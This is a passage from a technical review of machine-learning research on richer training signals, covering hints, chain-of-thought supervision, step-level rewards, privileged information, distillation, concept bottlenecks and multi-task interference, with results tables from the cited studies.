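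| 20,000 | 48.6% | 30.7% | 17.9 |
| 40,000 | 36.0% | 3.1% | 32.9 |
| 80,000 | 12.4% | 0.01% | 12.4 |

The hints helped most with the middle-sized training set. With less data, the network could not make full use of them, and with more, it began to succeed without them.

The network without hints reached zero error on its training images at all three sizes, so it had enough parameters to fit them, but the rules it learned did not carry over to new images. Another run shows that it could have learned a better rule. Gülçehre and Bengio trained a network with hints for one pass through 40,000 images, after which its test error was still 39%. They then continued without hints, and by the eighteenth pass the test error was zero. The hints were useful here because they gave gradient descent a better starting point.

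A larger network reached 6.7% error on 80,000 images without hints, so hints could have improved it by at most 6.7 points, compared with 12.4 for the smaller network. This fits the expectation that stronger learners need less help, but the researchers also searched extensively for good training settings for the larger network, so its size may not fully explain its lower error.

### What worked steps save

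*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how many examples a learner saves by training on intermediate steps from how much computation it saves. In this framework, a model answers a question by applying the same next-token rule T times, adding one token to the string each time, and the last token is the answer. The learner learns the rule either from questions and answers alone or from the full chains. The trained model takes T steps to answer in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the supervision.

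Let d be the VC dimension of the class of next-token rules, and T the number of tokens in a chain. Joshi and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed is at most of order T·d when the learner sees only the answers, and d·log T when it sees the full chains. For d = 10 and T = 1,000, leaving out constants, these bounds are 10,000 and about 100 examples. Full chains lower the bound because each one turns a single example into T next-token problems with known answers. A learner that sees only the answer has to allow for every chain that might have led to it, and there can be 2ᵀ of them.

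If the class is finite, the number of examples needed is instead bounded by the logarithm of the number of rules, with or without the steps. The parity example is similar, since telling 30 million sets apart takes only about 25 bits, and the steps saved just half of the examples. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) later proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that with full chains the number of examples need not depend on T at all. With answers alone, it can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at practically any rate in between, depending on the class. The VC dimension of the next-token rules doesn't determine which, so it isn't enough to predict how many examples the steps will save.

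The computational saving is larger. With full chains, the learner only has to find a next-token rule that fits known cases. If the rules are linear thresholds, which output 1 when a weighted sum of the latest bits reaches some value, linear programming can find one that fits in polynomial time. Joshi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn the same class in polynomial time without the chains, under a hardness assumption that follows from standard cryptographic assumptions. They regard this gap as perhaps the biggest advantage of training on chains of thought.

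None of these bounds considers how informative the particular steps are. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure that by looking at how easily the steps expose a wrong rule. Take all the rules h in the class whose answers differ from those of the true rule h\* on more than a share ε of inputs. The CoT information is

I(ε) = minimum over these h of −log P(h matches h\* in both steps and answer)

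The number of examples needed to bring the error below ε then scales as d/I(ε) instead of d/ε, where d again measures the size of the class. Suppose the hardest wrong rule to detect gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs but differs from the correct rule in its steps or answer on 50%. Detecting it takes about 100 examples on average from answers alone, and two with the steps. Here ε is 0.01 and I(ε) is 0.69, so one worked example is worth about 69 ordinary ones. Steps that have no connection to the answers add nothing. At the other extreme, a single example is enough if its steps spell out the whole rule.

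I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so in this analysis training on the steps cannot hurt, provided that some rule in the class gets both the steps and the answers right. It can hurt badly if the class can fit the answers but not the steps. In Altabaa and colleagues' extreme case, one rule answers every question correctly, but no rule reproduces the steps on any input. A learner that counts an example as wrong unless both the steps and the answer match will rate all rules equally bad and may choose any of them, although it would have found the correct rule if it had ignored the steps. A small model trained on a large model's solutions may face a milder version of this problem.

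A bigger class avoids that problem but can make each worked example less informative. I(ε) never rises as the class grows, and it can fall because the added rules may include wrong ones that imitate the correct steps. The total saving can still increase, since a bigger class needs more examples to begin with.

### Step scores and coverage

Worked steps show a learner what it should have done. The statistical case for step-by-step supervision is weaker when the supervision consists of rewards, which only score what a policy has already done. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from one total score per attempt is not much harder, in terms of the number of attempts needed, than learning from a score for each step. This result holds when the attempts cover the behaviour the learner wants to evaluate.

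They start from n attempts that an old policy made, each with H steps. The total score of an attempt is the sum of its step rewards, but the learner has only the total. It fits a model of the step rewards whose predictions for each attempt add up to roughly the observed total, and then treats those predictions as if they were step scores. When the learner uses them to estimate how well a new policy π would do, its error is at most of order

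H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of reward models it considers and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C is the coverage coefficient. It compares how often π and the old policy reach each situation and take each action there, and it equals the largest of these ratios. If π takes some action in 30% of attempts and the old policy in 3%, C is at least 10. If the old policy never takes it, C is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

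Surprisingly, covering single actions is enough. Suppose there are ten steps with two possible actions each. The old policy chooses at random, and π always chooses the good action. If a situation is defined only by its step number, π is twice as likely as the old policy to choose the good action at each step, so C = 2. But π is 1,024 times as likely to get all ten actions right. Earlier analyses of learning from totals mostly relied on this much larger ratio.

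In Jia and colleagues' proof, total rewards constrain the step rewards because errors at different steps cannot cancel everywhere. An overestimate at one step can offset an underestimate at another, but many attempts pass through the same situation with different beginnings and endings. If the fitted model's errors on the beginnings varied a lot, its errors on the totals would vary too, and the fitting procedure keeps the errors on the totals small.

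This argument mostly fails for language models that choose one token at a time. Their situation is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage of actions then essentially becomes the coverage of whole attempts. In the ten-step example, C rises from 2 to 1,024. The guarantee is also loose for long attempts, since for a fixed C it lets the number of attempts grow with the cube of the number of steps.

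Coverage depends heavily on prior skill. Suppose a language model needs ten correct steps in a row and gets each one right with probability p. The coverage coefficient for a policy that always succeeds is 1/p¹⁰, which is about 3 if p is 0.9, 1,024 if p is 0.5, and ten billion if p is 0.1. A skilled model can therefore get nearly all the coverage it needs from its own attempts, but a weak model may never produce a success to learn from.

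Step scores help more when the policy can keep practising than when it learns from a fixed collection of attempts, because nobody can score a good step that none of those attempts contains. On a ten-step task, a practising policy that picks the right action with probability p = 0.5 at each step would find the right first action after about two tries, then the right second one, and so on, taking about 20 tries in total. With only a pass or fail at the end, it would need about 1,024 attempts to get its first success.

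A policy that can practise can produce step scores from final results by restarting from the middle of an attempt many times and recording how often it succeeds. One such score is the advantage of an action, which is how much better the policy does on average after taking that action than it does from that situation overall. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage leads to the same best policy as the true rewards. But a weak policy will have trouble estimating it, because if almost every restart fails, all the advantages are close to zero and it takes a great many restarts to tell them apart.

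Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step scores in practice probably comes from the limits of algorithms, not from a shortage of information in the totals. This fits the parity result, where 32 final labels contained enough information but gradient descent could not use it. Their theorem assumes that the learner can find the reward model that best fits the totals, which may be a hard search. It also assumes that the true reward model is among the candidates, much as Altabaa and colleagues' guarantee requires a rule that fits the steps. A learner given only final scores can therefore fail despite good coverage if its search is too weak, and no search method will help if none of its attempts succeed.

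## Experiments with attributes, concepts and teacher probabilities in classifiers

In *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) tested three kinds of privileged information about photographs: attributes, boxes drawn around the object, and written descriptions. They trained SVMs, mostly on 100 images from each of two groups. They compared an ordinary SVM with SVM+, which predicts each example's slack from the privileged information, and with their own method, Margin Transfer.

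Margin Transfer first trains an SVM on the privileged information and records how far each training example lies on the correct side of the boundary. It then trains an SVM on the images, requiring a wide margin for examples that were easy in the first step and a narrow one for those that were hard. For example, if an animal's attributes look like those of the wrong species, its photograph has little influence on the image classifier.

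The attribute experiment covered all 45 pairings of ten kinds of animal, with 85 attributes that another model had estimated from the images. Margin Transfer beat the ordinary SVM on 32 pairs and SVM+ did so on 27, but the gains were small. Margin Transfer added about 0.35 percentage points on average, with results ranging from a gain of 1.9 points (hippopotamus against rat) to a loss of 1.3 (giant panda against Persian cat). When the classifiers had to choose among all ten animals, the ordinary SVM was right 45.4% of the time. Using the attributes raised this to 46.4% with Margin Transfer but lowered it to 42.1% with SVM+.

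Boxes worked better with SVM+, which beat the ordinary SVM on 14 of 17 kinds of snake. For rugby balls, SVM+ raised accuracy from 76.1% to 82.9%, although a classifier that used only the inside of the box reached 71.1%. Written product descriptions did not help either method train a better picture classifier, even though a classifier could tell ties from shoes 99% of the time from the descriptions and 82% of the time from the pictures. Sharmanska and colleagues think the descriptions were all too easy to classify to show which pictures are hard.

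### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, proposed a method that also works with neural networks, called generalized distillation. A teacher first learns to predict the label from the privileged information x\*. Its outputs for example i become a list of probabilities sᵢ, which a setting called the temperature can make more even. A student that sees only x then minimises the average of

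(1 − λ)·loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ·loss(sᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where f(xᵢ) is the student's prediction and λ sets how much it imitates the teacher instead of fitting the true label yᵢ.

They tested the method on four artificial tasks with 50 input variables and 200 training examples. Both teacher and student were linear classifiers. λ was 1, so the student learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The last column, calculated from how the tasks are built, gives roughly the best accuracy any rule could reach from x.

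| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Plain student | Distilled student | Best possible from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true boundary, without the noise in the labels | 96% | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| The three variables that determine the label | 98% | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| The inputs without their noise | 90% | 68% | 70% | 75% |
| Three relevant variables, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% | 58% |

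In the first two tasks, x contained nearly everything the student needed, and the teacher made up for having only 200 examples, which were too few to estimate 50 weights well. In the other two, x lacked the information the student needed. Lopez-Paz and colleagues attribute the failure on the fourth task to the student's linear form. But if the three relevant variables are random for each example, as they describe, the student cannot tell from x which ones count, and a more flexible student would do hardly any better.

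### Testing the gains again

Provodin and colleagues repeated the two successful tasks with larger training sets.

| Training examples | Noisy labels: plain | Noisy labels: distilled | Relevant variables: plain | Relevant variables: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 95% | 84% | 96% |
| 500 | 92% | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| 5,000 | – | – | 97% | 97% |

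On the first task, the gain had disappeared by 2,000 examples. On the second, it had shrunk to one point at 2,000 and to zero at 5,000. Privileged information reduced the number of examples the student needed but did not raise the accuracy it could eventually reach.

Two further gains from the original paper had other causes. In one experiment, the teacher saw images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels and the student saw them at 7 × 7. The original training stopped after 50 passes through the data. Provodin and colleagues also saw the student's advantage at about 50 passes, but it soon disappeared when they trained all the models for longer. The student also needed a finished teacher, so training the two took 100 passes in total. In the other experiment, the models predicted the forces in the joints of a robot arm. The program divided the teacher's outputs by the temperature in a way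 that pushed the student's targets towards zero, and a student whose targets were all zero did best.

The researchers also examined TRAM, a method Collier and colleagues introduced in 2022. TRAM uses one network with two output branches, or heads. The shared lower layers are first trained with a head that also receives the privileged information. Those layers then stay fixed while the other head learns to predict the label without that information. Only this second head is used after training.

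In the original demonstration, a network was trained to fit a sine curve from 2,500 points. A careless annotator had given random labels to about 30% of them, and the privileged information marked which ones. TRAM fitted the curve better than a plain network after a short training run. Provodin and colleagues then replaced the marks with zeros, and TRAM did just as well, so its advantage came from the network's design. With enough training, both networks converged to the same flattened curve, about 70% of the true height, which is the average of the good and random labels.

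Collier and colleagues had also compared two sizes of network on the same number of examples. The full-size network gained slightly from TRAM, while one with 75% fewer parameters gained nothing. This might be because a network needs enough parameters to absorb privileged information. Provodin and colleagues suspect instead that the full-size network had not finished learning, and that TRAM's architecture helped it learn. They did not test this by training that network for longer, but their other results make it plausible.

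Training length can therefore make a size sweep misleading. If every model gets the same number of passes over the data, training may end before some sizes reach their best accuracy. A richer signal that only speeds up learning will then appear to help only those sizes. Researchers can check for this by training the plain model until it stops improving. Replacing the privileged information with a constant, as in the TRAM test, shows whether a gain comes from the information or from changes to the network.

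Finally, Provodin and colleagues tried both methods on four real data sets. In the first, the task was to predict whether a customer of an online shop would make a purchase, and the privileged information was whether the customer clicked on the product or added it to the cart. Scores for the first two data sets measure how well the model ranks the cases, from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect ranking. Scores for the other two are accuracies in per cent.

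| Data set | Plain network | TRAM | Generalized distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.1 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

The teachers' scores show that the privileged information was useful to a model that had access to it. The students did not benefit, and TRAM lost 2.5 points on the last data set. These results are strong evidence against the two methods when data is plentiful, since three of the data sets have between about 90,000 and 900,000 records. They are weaker evidence about small data sets, where the artificial tasks did show a gain. All the networks had two layers, so the experiment could not show an effect of model size.

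### Concepts as a bottleneck and as extra targets

Attributes can also serve as targets for a larger network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this on the bird photographs and on 36,369 knee X-rays, for which radiologists had recorded ten signs of arthritis, such as bone spurs, and an overall grade. In a concept bottleneck, the network first predicts these concepts and then predicts the label from the predicted concepts alone. A network with concepts as extra targets also predicts them, but it does not have to use those predictions to predict the label.

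The researchers trained the bottleneck in three ways. In joint training, both parts learn at the same time. In sequential training, the first part is trained first, and the second part then learns from its predictions. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concepts instead. The X-ray column gives the root mean square error on a grade from 0 to 3.

| Network | Accuracy on birds | Error on X-rays |
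|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Concepts as extra targets | 83.8% | 0.425 |
| Bottleneck, joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |

On the birds, the extra targets added 1.3 points, while the bottlenecks lost 2.4 to 6.8 points. On the X-rays, every version with concepts had a lower error than the plain network. The sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data there matched the plain network trained on all of it. On the birds, the bottleneck did not reduce the amount of training data needed.

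The X-ray concepts are especially suitable because radiologists use them to decide the grade. A formula for a simple linear case in the same paper shows why this matters. Suppose the label depends on the d input variables only through k concepts. Let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the variances of the noise in the concepts and the label. With many training examples, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's excess error to the plain model's is at most

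[(k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 100 inputs and equal noise in the concepts and the label, the ratio is at most 0.55. If the concepts have a tenth of the label's noise variance, it falls to 0.18. So a short list of accurate concepts saves the most data, provided it contains everything the label depends on.

An incomplete list takes away that advantage. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, warns that a bottleneck may lose input information that the experts' concepts do not capture. Suppose that ten of the 200 bird species form five pairs with identical attributes. A bottleneck that predicted every attribute correctly would still have to guess within each pair, which alone would make it misclassify about 2.5% of all photographs. Noisy attributes can cause a much greater loss. A bottleneck that passed on only the per-photograph attributes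 could hardly beat the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues reached with them, even if it predicted them perfectly.

The voted attributes in the experiment probably distinguish most of the species, so the bottlenecks must have done worse on the birds for another reason. They predicted 97% of the concepts correctly, but with 112 concepts this still means three or four mistakes per photograph. The joint bottleneck may do better because it can adjust its concept scores to carry other information about the species. Margeloiu's tests support this, since the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. A network with concepts as extra targets avoids the problem because it can use any other feature of the image to predict the species.

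How much the concepts help also depends on the test. In another experiment, the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The plain network was 37.3% accurate, and the joint bottleneck was 51.8% accurate. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds, and the network could not predict them from the background.

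These experiments needed people to annotate the concepts. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models trained to match images with text have since removed this requirement, and most newer concept bottlenecks use one called CLIP. These bottlenecks depend on what CLIP learned from its training data, so a gain in accuracy over a network trained from scratch would not show how much the concepts themselves helped.

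### Finer labels

A label can also be richer because it is more specific, such as "herring gull" instead of "gull". This can help a limited learner represent a rule. Suppose the waterbirds in a collection are either very light or very heavy, while all landbirds are of medium weight. A classifier that applies a single threshold to weight cannot separate waterbirds from landbirds. A classifier trained on three labels (light waterbird, landbird and heavy waterbird), with one linear score for each, can separate all three, and the two kinds of waterbird can then be merged. A network with a hidden layer could learn the two coarse classes directly, without the finer labels.

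Finer labels also have drawbacks. Each label has fewer examples, and the learner has to fit distinctions that may not matter for the final task. A small model that only needs to recognize whether a bird is a gull could waste much of its capacity on telling gulls apart.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

A teacher's probabilities can express similarities between species without adding new categories. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that students often did worse when their teachers were more accurate. Their student for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was an 18-layer network called ResNet18. They also tried using the teacher only early in training and finishing with the true labels alone.

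| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error, teacher used throughout | Student's error, teacher used early only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.24% | – |
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

When the student imitated a teacher throughout training, it did worse than with ordinary training, and the most accurate teacher gave the worst result. Every teacher helped when the student stopped imitating early. Cho and Hariharan suggest that a small student cannot fit both the teacher and the true labels, and that late in training it imitates the teacher better but fits the labels less well. Whether the richer signal appeared to help or harm again depended on training length, although the ranking of the teachers stayed the same.

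They tested two explanations for that order. The first is that a confident teacher's probabilities are close to a plain label, so they might contain less information. But evening out the probabilities with a higher temperature did not remove the effect. They preferred the second, that the student lacks the capacity to imitate a large teacher. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, one student disagreed with its smallest teacher on 4.1% of the test images and with its largest on 4.8%.

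However, the same student disagreed with each of these teachers on only about 0.2–0.3% of the training images, and more often on new images. Which functions the student's training finds may therefore matter more than how many it can represent. This is only a rough test, though, because a student and teacher that agree on the most likely category may still assign different probabilities.

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, also found that a small student can learn less from a better teacher. Their student had two convolutional layers (the layers that detect local patterns in an image), and the teachers had between four and ten. As the teacher grew, the student's accuracy first rose and then fell. When they kept a ten-layer teacher and made the student smaller, the student's gain over ordinary training also grew and then shrank.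 The gain rose and fell with capacity in the invented bird networks too, but here it was measured on real images.

As a remedy, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a medium-sized "teacher assistant", which learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. It raised the student's accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points over direct distillation on five tasks, including ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 66.6% to 67.4%. Cho and Hariharan tried a similar chain of three networks and got almost the same result as with the large teacher alone. Mirzadeh and colleagues tuned each method over 120 trials and reported the best test accuracy, so some of their smaller gains could come from selecting lucky runs.

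### Distillation scaling laws

The most extensive evidence on the capacity gap comes from language models, which are classifiers too, with each possible next token as a category. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model's average loss in predicting the next token. Their formula for the student's loss L_S has the form

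L_S = L_T + G·(A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the experiments. G depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss that the student would reach by ordinary training. It grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

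A better teacher has a lower loss but leaves a larger gap between its loss and the student's. In an invented example, a teacher with a loss of 2.6 might leave a gap of 0.3, for a student loss of 2.9. A teacher with a loss of 2.3 might leave a gap of 0.5, which lowers the student's loss to 2.8. A teacher with a loss of 2.1 might leave a gap of 0.75, which raises the student's loss to 2.85, so the second teacher is the best of the three for this student.

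The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Training the teacher for longer can therefore harm a small student, just as making the teacher bigger can. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that the best teacher is about two and a half times as large as the student. Busbridge and colleagues explain this rule as a special case for teachers that each have the most efficient amount of training for their size. In their account, capacity includes both the functions a model can represent and how well it can be optimised, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine the capacity gap between teacher and student.

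They also constructed a simple case in which a better teacher provably produces a worse student. Suppose the true function is the sum of four independent components, each with a coefficient of 1. A model may use any coefficients whose squares add up to at most 1, and the student can represent only the first component. A teacher with the same limitation learns that component with a coefficient of 1. The student copies it, and both have an error of √3, or about 1.73. A teacher that can represent all four components does best by giving each a coefficient of 0.5, which reduces its own error to 1. But fitting the other three components lowers the first coefficient, which is the only one the student can copy, so the student's error rises to about 1.80.

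Real networks have no such fixed budget, but the researchers saw a similar pattern in small networks on an artificial problem that mixed easy and hard cases. A medium-sized student did worse when its teacher was too wide, or when a wide teacher had too much training data. A very small student could not learn the task from any teacher, and a large enough student could match its teacher.

Another proposed reason is overconfidence. Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, found that larger teachers may be too sure of their answers for a student to imitate them effectively. If overconfidence were the whole explanation, raising the temperature to soften the teacher's probabilities should help, but this did not remove the gap in Cho and Hariharan's experiments, and Busbridge and colleagues got their best students without any softening.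 Overconfidence may still contribute in smaller image experiments, where models see the same examples many times.

The advantage of distillation over ordinary training also depends on how much data the student has. Busbridge and colleagues found that with enough tokens or computation, ordinary training always matches or beats distillation, and that larger students need more to reach this point. At a given budget, larger students were therefore more likely to benefit from a teacher, probably because a small student is already close to the best it can do. When the budget included the computation used to train the teacher, distillation into a single student was always worse than ordinary training. The teachers had trained on different text from the students, so part of the benefit at small budgets may come from that extra text.

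Experiments on images found the opposite effect of training length. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, found that distillation worked best with very long training, and they trained a ResNet50 student to 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a record for that network at the time. Busbridge and colleagues could not fully explain the disagreement, but they note that the image models saw a limited set of pictures many times, while their own students saw mostly new text. A student that has used up its labelled examples may still learn from a teacher's probabilities, but one with a steady supply of new text can learn the same things from the text.

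## Experiments on learning several tasks in one network

Attributes and teacher probabilities give a network more detail about the answer it has to learn. An extra task can be less closely related to that answer and may come with its own data, as when one network learns to translate English into both Spanish and Chinese. Networks that learn several tasks usually use hard parameter sharing, in which a shared module turns the input into a list of numbers, called features, and each task has a small output module that computes its answer from them. The bird network with attributes as extra targets has this form, while language models that learn many tasks from written instructions usually share the output module too. In these experiments, capacity mostly means the number of features, called the width of the shared module, or the number of parameters, which grows with the width.

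An extra task can also make the network worse at the main task, which is called negative transfer. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) dates the first study of this to 2005 and measures it by the rise in test error. It lists four possible causes: differences between the two sets of data, an unsuitable method, poor data for the extra task and poor data for the main one.

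The list does not include model size, but a narrow shared module may lack room for all the features the tasks need. A wider module would solve that problem, but it might not help if the tasks conflict, meaning that training on one task spoils features another needs even though there is room for both.

### Two tasks with one or two features

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) works out the effect of width for linear networks. Suppose the input x is a list of d numbers, and the correct answers for two tasks are θ₁·x and θ₂·x, plus noise. The shared module computes r weighted sums of the inputs, and each output module computes a weighted sum of those.

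With r = 2, the network can use θ₁·x as one feature and θ₂·x as the other. Each output module then uses only its own task's feature. Separate training would give the same solution, so training the tasks together neither helps nor hurts either one.

With r = 1, there is only one feature, b·x, and an output module can do no more than multiply it by a number:

prediction for task i = aᵢ·(b·x)

To keep the algebra simple, let b, θ₁ and θ₂ have length 1, and let the inputs be uncorrelated with variance 1. The best multiplier is aᵢ = b·θᵢ. Leaving out the noise, the remaining error is 1 − (b·θᵢ)², which is the squared sine of the angle between b and θᵢ. If θ₁ and θ₂ are an angle φ apart (up to 90 degrees), the best compromise for b lies halfway between them, and each task has an error of

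sin²(φ/2)

This is zero if the two tasks have the same weights. At 60 degrees it is 0.25, a quarter of the variation in the correct answers, and at 90 degrees it is 0.5.

The compromise can still be worthwhile, because the examples of both tasks help to determine b. Suppose each task has n examples and the noise also has variance 1. A model trained on one task has to estimate d weights, which adds an error of about d/n. The shared feature has about as many weights but twice as many examples, so it adds only about d/2n. Sharing therefore helps roughly when sin²(φ/2) is less than d/2n. With 100 inputs and 1,000 examples per task, the tasks can be up to about 26 degrees apart. With 10,000 examples, the limit is about 8 degrees, because adding the other task's data reduces the error by less.

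Adding a second task can make the first worse even when the two tasks have similar weights. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, the weights of the two tasks were only about 16 degrees apart, but their inputs varied mostly in different directions. Adding the second task made the first worse when the second had few examples, and better when it had many. A small set of examples determines b well only in the directions in which its inputs vary, and in this simulation those were not the directions that mattered for the first task.

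The result for r = 2 is weaker for neural networks. It shows that a wide network has an optimal solution without transfer, but gradient descent may find a different solution in which the tasks share features.

### A check on six text tasks

Wu and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on six text-classification tasks, at widths from 5 to 500. The best widths for six separate networks added up to 1,205, while the best width for one network trained on all six tasks was 100. The table gives accuracies at the best widths.

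| Task | Separate networks | One network, width 100 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 76.4% | 96.0% | +19.6 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 82.3% | 90.8% | +8.5 |
| Customer reviews | 73.2% | 78.7% | +5.5 |
| Opinions | 86.7% | 87.0% | +0.3 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 91.5% | 89.5% | −2.0 |
| Types of question | 85.7% | 78.7% | −7.0 |

They take this to confirm that limiting the shared module helps tasks learn from each other. But the widest shared module they tried had 500 features, so the best width could not have exceeded 1,205. The drop in accuracy after its peak at 100 features is better evidence.

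The two largest gains are also doubtful. SST extends MR, and the researchers split the data at random, so some test sentences from one dataset may have appeared in the other's training set. Across the remaining four tasks, joint training lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Question classification lost the most, but the table doesn't show why. It may have needed a greater width, since all six tasks had to use the one that was best overall, or it may have conflicted with the other tasks.

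### Transfer and interference in image networks

In *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, Zhang, Hayes and Kanan (2021) trained networks with 29,000 to 1.85 million parameters on pairs of image collections. The three collections each had 100 categories and the same number of training images.

A change in accuracy can hide two opposite effects, interference and transfer, which were measured separately. Interference is the share of images the joint network gets wrong among those a single-task network gets right. Transfer is the share of the single-task network's mistakes that the joint network corrects. Suppose the single-task network is right on 60 of 100 images, and the joint network is right on 54 of those and on 10 of the other 40. Interference is then 10%, transfer is 25%, and accuracy rises from 60% to 64%.

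As the networks grew, interference generally fell and transfer rose. On Tiny-ImageNet, one of the collections, joint training made the smallest network worse overall and the largest one better, as one would expect if the small network lacked capacity. The rise in transfer also shows that a wider network need not keep its tasks separate, at least up to the largest size included. The researchers left out still wider networks because these overfitted.

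Interference never reached zero, but this doesn't prove that the tasks still conflicted. Two networks trained on the same images from different random starts also make different mistakes, so they would show some interference and some transfer even without a second task.

Another result is better evidence that network size was not the only problem. When both collections had equal weight in the loss, joint training consistently lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, the easiest of the three. When the weights changed automatically during training, only the two largest networks gained accuracy on it, so the smaller ones may have needed both more capacity and a better balance between the tasks.

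### Which tasks a narrow network drops

If there isn't room for everything, the network has to leave something out. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, calculated what this would be for a linear network with hard parameter sharing. They assign each feature a utility:

utility = frequency of the task × variation in the task's answers that the feature explains

The best shared module of width N keeps the N features with the highest utilities. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the examples and has four features, which explain 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the variation in its answers. Their utilities are 0.45, 0.27, 0.135 and 0.045. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has two features, which explain 70% and 30%, so their utilities are 0.07 and 0.03. A module of width 3 keeps only features of the common task. At width 4 it adds the rare task's main feature,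 but it needs width 6 to learn the rare task completely.

More training doesn't solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues trained networks on 32 such tasks for up to ten times longer, they found no further improvement. In another experiment, they withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Narrow networks learned some of the task each time it appeared, then lost it as they trained on the common tasks. Wider networks kept what they had learned and added to it.

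The same pattern appeared in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text mixed with new artificial tasks. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

The same calculation applies to extra targets, because giving a target more weight in the loss has the same effect as making it more frequent. A narrow network with many heavily weighted extra targets might therefore drop a feature that the main label needs. However, the tasks in the linear model share no features, so they can't help each other, and enough width always removes the competition between them. The model leaves out conflicts that don't come from limited width.

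### Translation and the ratio of parameters to data

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, varied both the size of the network and the amount of data. Their networks translated from English into several languages, sharing all their parameters, with a marker in the input to indicate the language. For a given language, they compared the test loss of a network trained on that language alone with that of a multilingual network:

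score = (loss alone − loss together) / loss alone

A negative score means interference, and a positive one means that the other languages helped.

In one comparison, Spanish had 15.2 million examples, about 20% of the training data. Interference from the other languages was severe in networks with 11 million and 44 million parameters and absent in the network with 176 million. With 704 million parameters, the other languages clearly helped.

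The amount of Spanish data mattered too. The network with 176 million parameters and 15.2 million Spanish examples gave a similar curve to one with 44 million parameters and 3.8 million examples. Both have about 11.6 parameters per Spanish example, and the other data went from helping to interfering at the same ratio of other data to Spanish data. A network that is large enough for a small data set can therefore be too small for a larger one. With 3.8 million Spanish examples, the largest network had over 10% lower loss when it also trained on 32 times as much data in other languages.

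Similar languages should interfere less with each other if they share more features. Adding French data improved results on Spanish more than adding Chinese data did when there were only 118,000 Spanish examples and the network was large enough. With the full Spanish data, the choice of the other language made little difference. The number of other languages also made little difference when their total amount of data stayed the same.

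The experiment does not completely separate the effect of limited capacity from the effect of having fewer training examples in each language. All networks trained for up to 100,000 steps, so a multilingual network that took a fifth of its examples from Spanish trained on about a fifth as many Spanish examples as the network trained on Spanish alone. Larger networks have more capacity for several languages, but they also usually learn more from each example, so having fewer examples in each language may have hurt them less.

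How much practice each language gets also depends on how often the training program picks it. Shaham and colleagues picked each language in proportion to its amount of data raised to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. If one language has 100 times as much data as another, the smaller one gets about 1% of the examples at T = 1 and about 28% at T = 5. Earlier research had mostly used T = 5. In the two larger networks, a T of 1 or 2 was often better both for languages with little data and for those with a lot. In the smaller networks, raising T mostly helped the languages with little data and hurt the others.

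### Negative transfer that width did not remove

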